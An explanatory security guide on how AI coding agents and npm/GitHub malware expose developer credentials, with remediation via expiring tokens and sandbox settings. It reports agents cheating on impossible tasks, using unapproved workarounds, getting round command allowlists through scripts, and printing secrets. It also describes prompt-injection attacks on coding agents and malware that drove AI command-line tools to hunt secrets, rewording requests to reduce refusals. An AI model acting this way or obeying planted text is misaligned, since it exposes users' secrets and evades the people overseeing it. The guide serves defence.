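*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays a security vendor's account of a less dramatic failure. Over ten sessions, a coding assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files that contained production passwords. When one such file was missing, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables instead. The account is weak evidence because the vendor has a product to sell, but the behaviour matches Goel's results with an OpenAI model. Most of the detailed accounts involve Claude models, probably because Anthropic publishes more such accounts. This doesn't show that other companies' models behave better.

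Anthropic's tests suggest that written instructions only partly restrain an agent. On impossible coding tasks, telling Opus 4.6 not to cheat cut its cheating rate from 50% to 23%. In tests with graphical interfaces, Anthropic left shortcuts within reach, such as a credential that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these slightly less often than its predecessor, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. An instruction to leave credentials alone is worth writing, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to protect a production key.

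Human supervision is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* divides agents' autonomy into six levels, and from the fifth level up a person reviews only the finished work, such as a pull request. That reviewer could approve a good pull request without learning that the agent had used a colleague's token to open it.

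### Agents steered by planted text

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor that exposed developers' SSH keys to prompt injection. An attacker could plant an instruction in a public issue, a bug report that anyone can file. An agent that read the issue could open the key files and send them to the attacker through its own web tool, without the developer seeing an approval prompt. Reading issues, opening local files and contacting websites are all normal features of a coding agent, and together they make up what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

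The same researchers examined eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed because the vendors were still dealing with the findings. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and took the programs apart to see how their permission checks worked. In all eight, outside text could reach the model and steer it by at least one route. Without the user approving anything, the researchers could make five of the eight run any command they chose, and could make four of the eight send out data from anywhere on the machine.

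These researchers did not manage to steal files through planted text in half of the agents. The problems they found came mainly from weak rules in the program around the model, such as letting file tools read outside the project folder, and from mistakes in how developers had implemented the rules. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix either. All eight agents also loaded instruction files from the project folder, and seven did so without telling the user. A developer who opens a stranger's repository with such an agent may be giving it the stranger's instructions.

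These figures are counts of products that were vulnerable in 2025, and some vendors have probably fixed the flaws since. They don't measure the odds that a single planted instruction will work, which also depend on the model and on how many times the attacker can try. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to steer. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting malicious attacks on agents, and scored between them on coding tests.

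Build servers have the same weakness. Claude Code has a version for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs when code changes. GMO Flatt Security found that an example configuration from Anthropic let any outside contributor obtain a repository's GitHub token and take over the repository. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

All of these were demonstrations, as was the Jira attack on Cursor. Malware has caused the largest confirmed thefts from developers' machines, and the first malware to use AI agents started them directly.

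### The s1ngularity theft

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with millions of downloads a week. In August 2025, an attacker obtained the token for publishing Nx packages to npm, the main JavaScript package registry. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the way in was a vulnerable GitHub Actions job. The attacker used the token to publish more than a dozen malicious versions of Nx packages. On a developer's machine, the theft went as follows:

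1. The malware ran with the developer's own access when the developer installed the package.
2. Its ordinary code collected environment variables, the developer's GitHub token and any npm token.
3. It looked for three AI command-line tools: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and told it to write a list of files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets.
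4. It tried to collect the listed files.
5. It used the developer's GitHub login to create a public repository in the developer's own account, and uploaded everything there.

Because of the last step, the attacker didn't need their own server, and anyone could read the stolen data, which the malware had encoded but not encrypted. The repositories' names began with "s1ngularity", which gave the attack its name. The malware also changed some victims' shell startup files so that opening a new terminal would shut down the computer.

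GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, archived the repositories before GitHub removed them. It found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. GitHub, npm, AWS and OpenAI credentials were the most common types. About 85% of the infected machines were Macs.

GitHub deleted the public repositories quickly, but the stolen tokens kept working. On the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after the deletion, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid. A day and a half later the figure was almost 80%. It fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens itself. Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organisations, and most said they hadn't known about the leak until then.

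The attackers took advantage of this delay on 28 August, using the working GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, of which 2,399 contained at least one secret. They exposed 82,901 secrets in total, 11,168 of them valid. This second phase exposed about 35 times as many secrets as the first, and about ten times as many valid ones, and the attackers didn't have to infect another machine. In a third phase, starting on 31 August, they used two stolen accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

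One reason to rank GitHub tokens high in a credential inventory is that a token with read access to private repositories also exposes every password left in them.

### Why the investigators' figures differ

Wiz and GitGuardian studied the same attack and published somewhat different numbers.

| What they counted | GitGuardian | Wiz | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims of the first phase | 1,079 repositories containing a secret | Over 1,700 users | GitGuardian counted repositories from about 15 hours on 27 August; Wiz estimated the total and had data on just over 1,000 cases |
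| Secrets taken in the first phase | 2,349, about half of them valid | Over 2,000, all verified | Different samples, and probably different times and ways of checking |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | 33% | About 50% | Unclear; the samples differed, and the two may have counted tools differently |
| AI searches that succeeded | 95 of 366 systems (26%) | Under a quarter | GitGuardian counted lists written; Wiz counted searches that led to stolen data |
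| Private repositories exposed | 10,767 | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | Wiz gives a minimum; GitGuardian has its own archive of GitHub activity |

The 1,079 repositories probably came from fewer than 1,079 machines, although GitGuardian calls them "systems" in its summary. Wiz found that some victims had several repositories because the malicious package had run more than once.

The two companies' results for the AI searches agree more closely than the table may suggest. Wiz's success rate would probably be a little lower than GitGuardian's, because an AI tool could write a list that led to nothing useful.

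### What the refusals show

Of the 366 systems, 271 produced no list, and refusals explain only part of that. Some AI tools refused on the grounds that the request looked like an attempt to steal credentials. GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, and that this may be a valuable, if unintended, security control.

Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its searches failed because its default settings kept it inside the project folder. Other searches failed because the AI account had run out of credit, the login didn't work, or the tool still needed the user to accept a warning. Many of the searches that finished covered only Nx's own folder and produced the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

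Gemini's folder limit stopped about the same share of searches as Claude's refusals did. The limit is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the request. The attacker rewrote the request twice during the attack, and the version that claimed to be an authorised security test got more refusals. An attacker with more time could have kept rewriting until the refusals went down, so refusals are not a reliable protection for developers.

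The AI searches added few secrets, and almost everything of value came from the ordinary code in step 2. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in more than 20,000 stolen files, compared with over 2,000 verified secrets in the attack as a whole. Wiz says that AI can make malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also less consistent, because more can go wrong. A fixed list of file paths would probably have worked better in this attack.

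That conclusion may not hold for newer agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes a test of ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven security testing that attackers have also used. GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave ARTEX no secret scanner. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key that the next commit had deleted. It began searching within 13 seconds, even when the request never mentioned credentials. The model then declined to use the credentials it found.

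Real attackers have got past that last step. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an ARTEX agent found a leaked application secret on public GitHub, logged in to the victim's Microsoft cloud account, and began taking data from its store of secrets five minutes after the search began. When some requests failed because they used the wrong interface version, the agent fixed them in about 28 seconds. Both examples involve repositories, not laptops, but the agent used everyday tools also found on a developer's laptop.

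An AI search also has an advantage in finding secrets that look like ordinary text. Ordinary scanners look for known key formats and long random strings. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found that two popular scanners often miss a password typed into a normal command. Saved approvals and session transcripts contain many such commands. A language model can often tell from the rest of the command that a word is a password.

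### The Shai-Hulud worms

The next large campaign used ordinary code to steal credentials. On 15 September 2025, malicious versions of several popular npm packages appeared, containing a worm named Shai-Hulud. Wiz (2025) believes the attackers started with GitHub tokens stolen in the s1ngularity attack, because some of the first infected packages belonged to known victims of that attack.

Whenever the worm found an npm token, it published malicious versions of every package the token's owner could change. Developers who installed those packages became the next victims. It searched for secrets with TruffleHog, a free scanner that defenders also use, and collected environment variables. On cloud servers, it also took the keys the provider supplies to the machine. It then tested the credentials it found. If a GitHub token worked, the worm could use it to publish the stolen data, take secrets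 stored in GitHub Actions, and copy an organisation's private repositories to public ones.

The second wave, on 24 November 2025, searched local files more systematically. GitGuardian found that the malware ran a structured scan of the machine in about two-thirds of infections, and that the attackers seemed to have added a separate collector for cloud credentials. Security Boulevard (2025) counted 1,071 working GitHub credentials, roughly three in ten of the exposed secrets that still worked. Versions from November and December could also wipe data, according to Akamai (2026).

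The wave of May 2026, "Mini Shai-Hulud", began when attackers exploited a mistake in how TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, handled pull requests on GitHub Actions, according to Akamai. This step did not require a stolen credential, so removing keys from laptops could not have prevented it, though it would have left the worm less to steal afterwards. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility and published the worm's source code, so other criminals can now adapt it.

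That published version searched 189 fixed locations for secrets. A new version appeared on 4 August 2026 in keyv, a storage library with more than 600 million downloads a month. GitGuardian (2026) counted 469 locations in the new version's search list. Linux locations rose from 89 to 290, macOS from 88 to 129 and Windows from 12 to 50. If the new version had administrator rights, it also searched every user's files, whereas the old one searched only the current user's home folder.

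The new locations include files belonging to Cursor, Codex, Gemini and three other AI agents, as well as more cloud tools, build systems and cryptocurrency wallets. GitGuardian's breakdown doesn't mention password managers. Thieves had been interested in AI logins since the s1ngularity attack a year earlier, but the worm checked many more tools. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) likewise reports that the August worm collected credentials for Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Gemini, along with SSH keys and keys for four cloud providers.

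Attackers can steal more than the AI tools' own logins from the tools' files. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of the Claude Code settings file that stores permanently approved commands, including an administrator's cloud key and dozens of root logins for servers. About 2% of the 103,617 repositories that exposed the file had a sensitive secret in it. These figures cover only files that someone had published by mistake.

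The August worm also used the AI tools to spread. It added start-up hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically, to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code inside infected repositories. Elastic Security Labs warns that a developer could be infected by opening such a repository, without installing a package. With the right kind of stolen GitHub token, the worm could plant these hooks in up to 50 branches of each repository. It listed the author of its changes as "claude" to make them look routine.

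Elastic counted over 400 compromised packages and GitGuardian more than 800. Elastic was writing during the attack, which probably explains most of the difference. The last known malicious package appeared about 15 hours after the first.

### The latest attacks

The worm returned twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) calls this a return after 111 days. That must refer to this particular payload, since the keyv attack had happened only a month earlier.

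On 8 October, researchers found a related worm in the npm package of Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. That isolation didn't protect developers, because they install the package on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) says that the worm was detected about 11 minutes after the package was published. The worm searched local files and browser profiles, and took wallets and the settings of several AI tools.

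The Tensorlake worm also monitored the GitHub token it had stolen. Under some conditions, it could wipe the developer's home folder if the owner revoked the token. It is therefore safer to switch off an infected machine first, and then revoke the token from another computer.

A separate worm called "testmetest" came to light later in October. ilsoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) reports that it had infected 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with signs of activity since July. It too used the automatic start-up features of AI coding assistants. Some versions hid their first command in a build file, so a developer who checked the package for install scripts would have found none. Since version 12, npm has blocked one common type of install script by default, which gives attackers a reason to look for other ways in.

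In November, an attacker used stolen GitHub accounts to target repositories in a campaign that Aikido named "wfx-loot". Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to test access to 61,764 repositories, and that the malware ran in more than 1,800. It ran mainly on build servers, but it searched for credentials that can also be found on laptops, including SSH and cloud credential files, shell histories, and tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot.

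The malware also gave the attacker ways to get back in later. It created new long-lived AWS keys, changed an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and set up Azure applications to accept logins from the infected repository. Revoking a stolen key doesn't undo these changes, so the victim has to search each cloud account for them.

### Malware that takes the Mac keychain

These worms run unattended and mostly take credentials that don't need to be unlocked. Infostealers aimed at Mac users often target the keychain too, and get into it by tricking the user. The best-known example is Atomic macOS Stealer, which its makers have sold to other criminals since 2023. It usually arrives as a fake installer or through a web page that persuades the visitor to paste a command into the terminal.

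The malware then shows a window that looks like a normal macOS password request. If the user types their login password, the malware checks that it is correct, copies the keychain file and sends both to the attacker. The older file-based keychain is encrypted with that password, so the attacker can open the copy on another computer.

The keychain's lists of trusted apps don't protect a copied keychain file. macOS applies them when a program requests an entry, and an attacker reading the copy doesn't go through macOS. Keys in the Secure Enclave are safer because the file doesn't contain them.

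Atomic Stealer captures the password in the way Anthropic described in the dispute over Claude Code's keychain entry. It works only if someone at the keyboard believes the fake window, which the worms don't require. A stricter keychain entry would do little against Atomic Stealer but would still help against the worms.

Attackers can use some credentials without breaking into the keychain, because a command-line tool will use its saved login for any program that runs it. Most s1ngularity victims used Macs, and the malware uploaded the data it stole only if it found GitHub's command-line tool and could create a repository with the developer's login.

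## Replacing long-lived secrets kept on disk

Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the s1ngularity attack kept working for days, because few owners had revoked them and few tokens had expired. Developers can limit the damage from such a theft in advance by deleting unneeded credentials, narrowing the permissions of the rest, and replacing long-lived secrets with ones that expire. An agent can still read whatever remains on disk, but any credentials it copies will give access to less, and for a shorter time.

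### Deleting and narrowing

The developer should revoke each unneeded key at the service before removing it from the file. On the example laptop, the first key to revoke is the AWS administrator key from the old tutorial. AWS lets the owner deactivate a key and reactivate it later, so a developer who suspects that a script still needs the key can deactivate it for two weeks and see whether anything breaks.

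GitHub tokens have no such trial period. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a forgotten token can stay valid for a year after its last use before GitHub removes it. Deleting a token also deletes any deploy key (an SSH key for a single repository) created with it, which can stop a server from fetching new code.

Limiting what a credential can access reduces the damage from theft, even if the thief uses it immediately. There may be no simple way to replace the production database password in Cursor's MCP file with one that expires, but the developer can create a database account that can only read test data and give the MCP server that account's password instead. The agent can still run queries, but a thief who copies the file can't use the password to read customer records.

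### Expiring replacements

The table gives the main replacements for the four kinds of lasting secret that matter most on a typical machine.

| Lasting secret | Replacement | Lifetime | Permissions that remain | Still on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | `aws login` | 15 minutes, renewed for up to 12 hours | Those of the identity chosen at login | Credentials, refresh token and its private key |
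| AWS access key | IAM Identity Center login | 8 hours by default | Every role assigned to the developer | Sign-in token and role credentials |
| Permanent SSH key | SSH certificate | Often one day | Those of the user it names | Private key and certificate |
| Classic GitHub token | Fine-grained token | Chosen by the developer | Selected repositories and actions | The token, wherever the developer saves it |
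| Classic GitHub token | Token issued through a GitHub App | 8 hours; refresh token 6 months | Whatever both the app and the developer may do | Usually both tokens |
| npm publishing token | Trusted publishing | One release | Releasing one package from one workflow | No publishing secret |

#### AWS sessions

AWS (2025) introduced `aws login` in November 2025. The command opens a browser, where the developer signs in or picks an existing session, and AWS issues temporary credentials to the command-line tool. AWS's *Login credentials provider* lists their lifetime as 15 minutes. The tool renews them automatically for up to 12 hours, after which the developer has to log in again. Running `aws logout` deletes the saved credentials, though an earlier copy presumably works until it expires.

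The tool renews the credentials with a refresh token, which it keeps in the same folder. AWS ties this token to a private key using DPoP, which makes a stolen token useless without its key. But *aws-config 1.8.18* (docs.rs), part of AWS's toolkit for the Rust language, reads the private key from the same file as the refresh token, so anyone who copies the file gets both. DPoP therefore helps only if the token leaks without the key, for example through a log.

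An `aws login` session has the same permissions as the identity the developer signs in with, which can be the root user, who controls the whole account. An administrator who switches to `aws login` therefore still leaves administrator access on disk for much of the day.

Companies that use IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, have a similar command, `aws sso login`. Administrators can set the sign-in session to last from 15 minutes to 90 days, according to AWS's *User interactive sessions*. The cached sign-in token can give more access than the role in use, because, as Red Canary explains, a thief can exchange it for the credentials of any role assigned to that person. A developer working in a read-only role may therefore have a token in the cache folder that can be used to get administrator access.

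#### SSH certificates

An SSH certificate adds an expiry date to a key. OpenBSD's *PROTOCOL.certkeys* defines it as a key, some identity information and usage options, signed by a certificate authority whose own key the server trusts. GitHub's *About SSH certificate authorities* suggests that a company issue each developer a new certificate every morning that expires at the end of the day. The private key stays on disk, but servers that accept only certificates refuse it once the certificate has expired.

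On GitHub, a certificate lets its holder act as the named user throughout the organisation's repositories. The issuer can restrict it to certain network addresses, which stops a thief from using a copy elsewhere. The organisation can cancel a certificate early only by removing the certificate authority, which invalidates everyone else's certificates too. A short lifetime makes it less likely that the organisation will need to do this.

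GitHub introduced certificates as an enterprise feature, but ordinary OpenSSH servers also support them. For the three-server shop in the example, running a certificate authority may not be worth the trouble, and the authority's key would become the most valuable secret in the company. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends the simpler measure of giving the agent a read-only deploy key. The key doesn't expire, but it only lets the agent fetch code from one repository.

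#### GitHub tokens

A classic GitHub token can give access to every repository the developer can reach. A fine-grained token covers repositories owned by one person or organisation. The developer can limit it to particular repositories and actions, such as reading code or opening pull requests, though it can always read public repositories. The shop's agent would usually need one repository, with write access to code and pull requests. The agent rarely needs the separate "workflows" permission, and leaving that out prevents a thief from using the token to change the repository's automated jobs.

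Fine-grained tokens don't have to expire. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) says GitHub allowed unlimited lifetimes for personal projects because developers said they needed that option in order to give up classic tokens. For organisations, the default limit is 366 days for fine-grained tokens, and there is no default limit for classic ones.

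A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own name, can get shorter-lived tokens when a developer logs in through it. The access token expires after eight hours and the refresh token after six months, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*. The app's maker has to turn expiry on, so a developer should check whether a tool's login is short-lived.

#### npm publishing

GitHub, which owns npm, has already made some of these changes mandatory. It revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens on 9 December 2025. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), `npm login` now gives a two-hour session. Tokens with publishing rights last at most 90 days, though read-only tokens can still last much longer.

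Trusted publishing removes the publishing token from the laptop. Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens*, an account of one blockchain developer's move to it, describes the exchange:

1. A maintainer registers the build job that may publish the package.
2. When that job runs, the build service issues a signed statement of which job it is.
3. npm checks the statement against the registration.
4. If they match, npm returns a short-lived token for that one package, and the job discards it after use.

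PyPI, the Python package index, has the same feature and limits these tokens to 15 minutes, according to its *Security model*. npm so far supports the feature only on cloud-hosted build machines, and a job that installs private packages still needs a read-only token.

Trusted publishing moves the risk to the build job, because anyone who can take over that job can publish. The TanStack attack began there. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* judged trusted publishing not ready for critical packages, partly because it couldn't enforce two-factor authentication, and rated publishing from a maintainer's own computer safer.

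With staged publishing, the build job uploads a new version, but npm doesn't release it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub made staging the default and direct publishing an option (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). A maintainer who can't use trusted publishing can create a token that only stages versions. That token can still change which existing version users get by default, so a thief could point them back to an old release with a known flaw. npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens in January 2027.

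### How much time expiry takes from a thief

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime and nobody revokes it, the thief can use it for half that lifetime on average. That is about six months for a year-long key and four hours for an eight-hour session, which is about 1,100 times less.

Now suppose that a worm needs five minutes to use what it finds. The last column shows how often the credential would expire first.

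| What the thief copies | Full lifetime | Average time left | Chance that it expires within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long key | 365 days | 182.5 days | 0.001% |
| `aws login` file with its refresh token | Up to 12 hours | Up to 6 hours | 0.7% for a 12-hour session |
| Eight-hour session | 8 hours | 4 hours | 1% |
| AWS temporary credentials alone | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 33% |

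Eight-hour sessions would have helped against the second phase of the s1ngularity attack, because nearly all the tokens stolen on the first day would have expired before the attackers used them on the second. If a worm uses stolen tokens within minutes, about 99 in 100 will still be valid.

Assuming that theft happens at a random moment also understates the risk, because a malicious package runs when someone installs it, typically during working hours, when a session is likely to be live. A developer who logs in for eight hours on 250 days a year has a live session only 23% of the time, so a thief who came at a random hour would usually find an expired one.

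A thief can also use a short session to create lasting access. The wfx-loot malware created new long-lived AWS keys, so four hours of access would have been enough. Denying the session permission to create keys or change roles prevents this, so a shorter lifetime can't replace narrower permissions.

Stealing a refresh token removes much of the protection that expiry provides. With `aws login`, it can extend a thief's access from 15 minutes to as long as 12 hours. With a GitHub App login, each renewal gives the thief a new eight-hour token and a new refresh token (GitHub, 2020), so access has no fixed end date as long as the thief keeps renewing.

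A thief who steals a refresh token faces two obstacles. First, the token may not be enough by itself, because GitHub's sample renewal request also includes a secret belonging to the app. However, an app that renews its own tokens from a laptop has to keep that secret there too. Second, services that replace refresh tokens usually cancel the old one, so if the thief renews first, the developer's tool stops working and requires a new login. An unexplained login prompt is therefore worth investigating, and the developer should revoke the app's access before logging in again.

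### A separate identity for the agent

If an agent uses the developer's login, everything it does appears in the service's logs as the developer's activity. Giving the agent a separate identity lets an investigator distinguish its actions from the developer's. The developer can also give that identity narrower permissions and revoke its access without losing their own.

For a small AWS account, the steps are:

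1. Create an IAM user, say `shop-agent`, that can only read the test environment.
2. Attach AWS's `SignInLocalDevelopmentAccess` policy, which permits the user to run `aws login`.
3. Run `aws login --profile agent` and sign in as that user in the browser.
4. Run the agent with that profile, under an operating-system account or in a sandbox that contains no other AWS login.

The last step matters because an agent running as the developer can choose another profile. A read-only role for the agent in Identity Center has the same weakness because the developer's sign-in token also works for their other roles, so the agent needs its own Identity Center user.

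CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, then shows which identity made each request. AWS's sample entries for `aws login` include the role, session name, network address and program used. An agent can also start the login itself. Under AWS's sign-in instructions for coding agents, listed in skills.sh's *signing-in-to-aws*, the agent asks first and then runs `aws login` in the developer's own shell. If the developer then picks their usual identity in the browser, the agent works under the developer's name.

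On GitHub, the developer can register a GitHub App for the agent, give it permission to write code and pull requests, and install it only on the repositories the agent needs. The app can issue tokens that last an hour, and GitHub labels pull requests opened with these tokens as a bot's. The author name on a commit is weaker evidence of who made it because anyone can set that name, as the August worm did when it used "claude". The app's private key doesn't expire and can produce new tokens, so it has to stay out of the agent's reach, for example in a credential broker. A fine-grained token from the developer's own account is easier to set up, but its actions appear under the developer's name.

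Giving an agent a narrow token doesn't remove the other credentials within its reach. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, a developer describes running the agent OpenClaw on a small separate computer with a GitHub token limited to one project. He had also turned off SSH agent forwarding, which would have let programs on that computer use his SSH keys.

He then asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository, but the attempt failed. The same request succeeded after he connected to the computer with VS Code to work on something else, because VS Code had made his GitHub login available to every program running under his account. The agent lost access whenever he disconnected. Running the agent under a separate operating-system account would probably have kept it from using his login, since the VS Code connection belonged to his account.

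### Signs that the repair has failed

The most common failure is leaving the old credential active. npm accepts tokens alongside trusted publishing until the maintainer disallows them in the settings, and Optimism warns that old tokens remain after an otherwise clean migration. A GitHub organisation that introduces SSH certificates still accepts ordinary SSH keys unless it requires certificates.

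Lifetime policies can leave similar gaps. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* explains that when an organisation sets a maximum lifetime for tokens, GitHub blocks members' longer-lived tokens from the organisation but doesn't revoke them. Those tokens may still give access to the owner's personal repositories. After each replacement, the developer should check on the service's settings page that the old credential is gone.

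Another sign is a plain-text credential file that reappears. Some older AWS toolkits can't use an `aws login` session, so a developer in a hurry may create a new access key to get the toolkit working. The AWS workaround is a setting called `credential_process`, which makes the toolkit request temporary credentials from the command-line tool. Repeating the inventory a week after the clean-up will catch most new credential files.

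Developers also return to a broad token when a narrow one blocks their work. With a fine-grained GitHub token, a developer still can't contribute to public repositories where they aren't a member, work across several organisations at once, or access GitHub's package registry. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) listed these gaps in March. An open-source maintainer is likely to run into at least one of them.

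A new token can also grant broad access. CCBR's *Fine-Grained Personal Access Tokens*, a guide from a bioinformatics group at the US National Cancer Institute, tells readers to set a 90-day expiry and select "All repositories". Such a token expires sooner than a classic one but may expose almost as much code.

Short lifetimes may not keep long-lived secrets off the disk. When GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens with compulsory expiry, DevClass quoted a developer who predicted that people would find trivial ways to reissue them automatically. A program that does this needs a long-lived credential of its own, which may end up on the same disk.

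A developer who needs a broad token for a rare task can create one with a one-day expiry, keep it out of the agent's environment and revoke it afterwards. If the task comes up every week, creating a narrow credential just for that task is better than leaving the broad one in place.

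## Blocking reads with permission rules, sandboxes and virtual machines

Some credentials have to stay on the laptop because the developer uses them every day, but the developer can still keep an agent from opening the files that contain them. The agent program can refuse a request to open the file, the operating system can block a running command from opening it, or the agent can run in a container or virtual machine that has no access to the home directory.

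### What each kind of block covers

The University of Vermont explains that Claude Code accesses files in two ways. Its built-in file tools run inside the Claude Code program, while shell commands and anything they start run as subprocesses.

Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs. When a tool reads a file, Claude Code has the file's exact path before opening it, so a rule that names a path works well. For a shell command, it can check only the command's text. A rule can stop `npm test` from starting, but the text doesn't show which files the tests will open.

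*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that weren't allowed to run `git` and did the same work through a Python script. It concludes that lists of permitted commands aren't secure. That is a good argument against relying on rules about command names, but it doesn't apply to rules about which paths the file tools may open.

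A sandbox restricts the running process. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file, regardless of the command's name, and applies the same limits to every subprocess.

| What tries to read the file | Permission rule denying the path | Sandbox around shell commands | Container or virtual machine without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own file tool | Blocks the read | No effect in Claude Code | Nothing to read |
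| A script or package installer run by the agent | May stop the command from starting | Blocks the read | Nothing to read |
| A local MCP server or hook | May stop a tool call, but not the server's own reads | No effect in Claude Code | Nothing to read, if it runs inside too |
| A program the developer starts in another terminal | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The second row includes the npm worms. If a sandboxed agent installs an infected package, the worm runs inside the sandbox and can't open the denied files. The sandbox doesn't protect a developer who installs the same package by hand outside it.

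### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

Claude Code and Codex don't enforce these limits themselves. They use features that the operating system already has.

Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, runs a program under a profile that lists what it may and may not do, such as reading a certain folder or opening a network connection. When the program tries to open a file, macOS checks the profile as well as the file's owner. Subprocesses get the same profile and can't drop it.

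Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that gives a command its own view of the file system. It can make some folders visible but read-only, and hide others by leaving them out or putting an empty folder in their place, so the command can't find key files in the hidden folders. Bubblewrap uses Linux namespaces, which let the kernel show different processes different files, networks and process lists.

Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. The program lists the folders it still needs, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. The program can tighten these limits later but can't loosen them. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for some machines where bubblewrap can't run.

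Both companies also use seccomp, a Linux filter on the requests a program can make to the kernel. Claude Code's filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. An SSH agent listens on such a socket, so a Linux developer who hides `~/.ssh` but doesn't install the filter may leave the keys loaded in the SSH agent available for signing.

### Claude Code's read settings

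According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The developer turns it on by typing `/sandbox` in a session or changing a settings file. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. But they can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each one.

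Turning on the sandbox without also blocking reads of credential files may make those reads less visible. In auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without an approval prompt, so a script that opens `~/.aws/credentials` may no longer trigger one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Users accept nearly all prompts anyway, so losing most of them may not matter much as long as the sandbox blocks the sensitive files.

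The sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools, web tools, hooks and local MCP servers all run outside it. A path therefore needs a permission rule for the file tools and a sandbox rule for shell commands. This configuration has both, using the main credential files on the example laptop:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.config/gcloud/**)",
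      "Read(~/.cursor/mcp.json)",
      "Read(~/.npmrc)",
      "Read(~/.zsh_history)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": [
        "~/.ssh",
        "~/.aws",
        "~/.config/gcloud",
        "~/.cursor/mcp.json",
        "~/.npmrc",
        "~/.zsh_history"
      ]
    },
    "network": {
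      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code adds the paths in `Read` deny rules to the sandbox, so the second list partly repeats the first. Writing both makes it easy to see what shell commands can't open. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox.

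These settings apply to every project if they are in `~/.claude/settings.json`. But a repository's own settings file can still loosen parts of the sandbox, for example by listing commands that run outside it. Recent versions of Claude Code ignore such entries in the repository if the developer saves the configuration in a separate file and loads it with the `--settings` option.

These rules can also block legitimate work. If `~/.npmrc` is hidden, the agent can't install private packages that need the token, and if `~/.aws` is hidden, it can't use even a harmless test profile. In these cases, Claude Code can mask a credential, which lets a command use it without reading it.

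A project's `.env` file needs a rule in the project's own `.claude/settings.json`, because Claude Code interprets relative sandbox paths according to where the settings file is. The same path in the user's settings would point inside `~/.claude` and leave the project's file unprotected. If the tests need the `.env` file, putting a test password in it is better than hiding the file.

The opposite approach is to block everything and then allow what the agent needs. Turning on `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other folders with user files, with a few exceptions. A developer can also deny reads of the home directory and use `allowRead` to permit reads of the project. Anthropic's October documentation says that when two rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies. The University of Vermont's August guide says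 that `allowRead` always takes precedence, so the behaviour may depend on the version, and the configuration needs testing.

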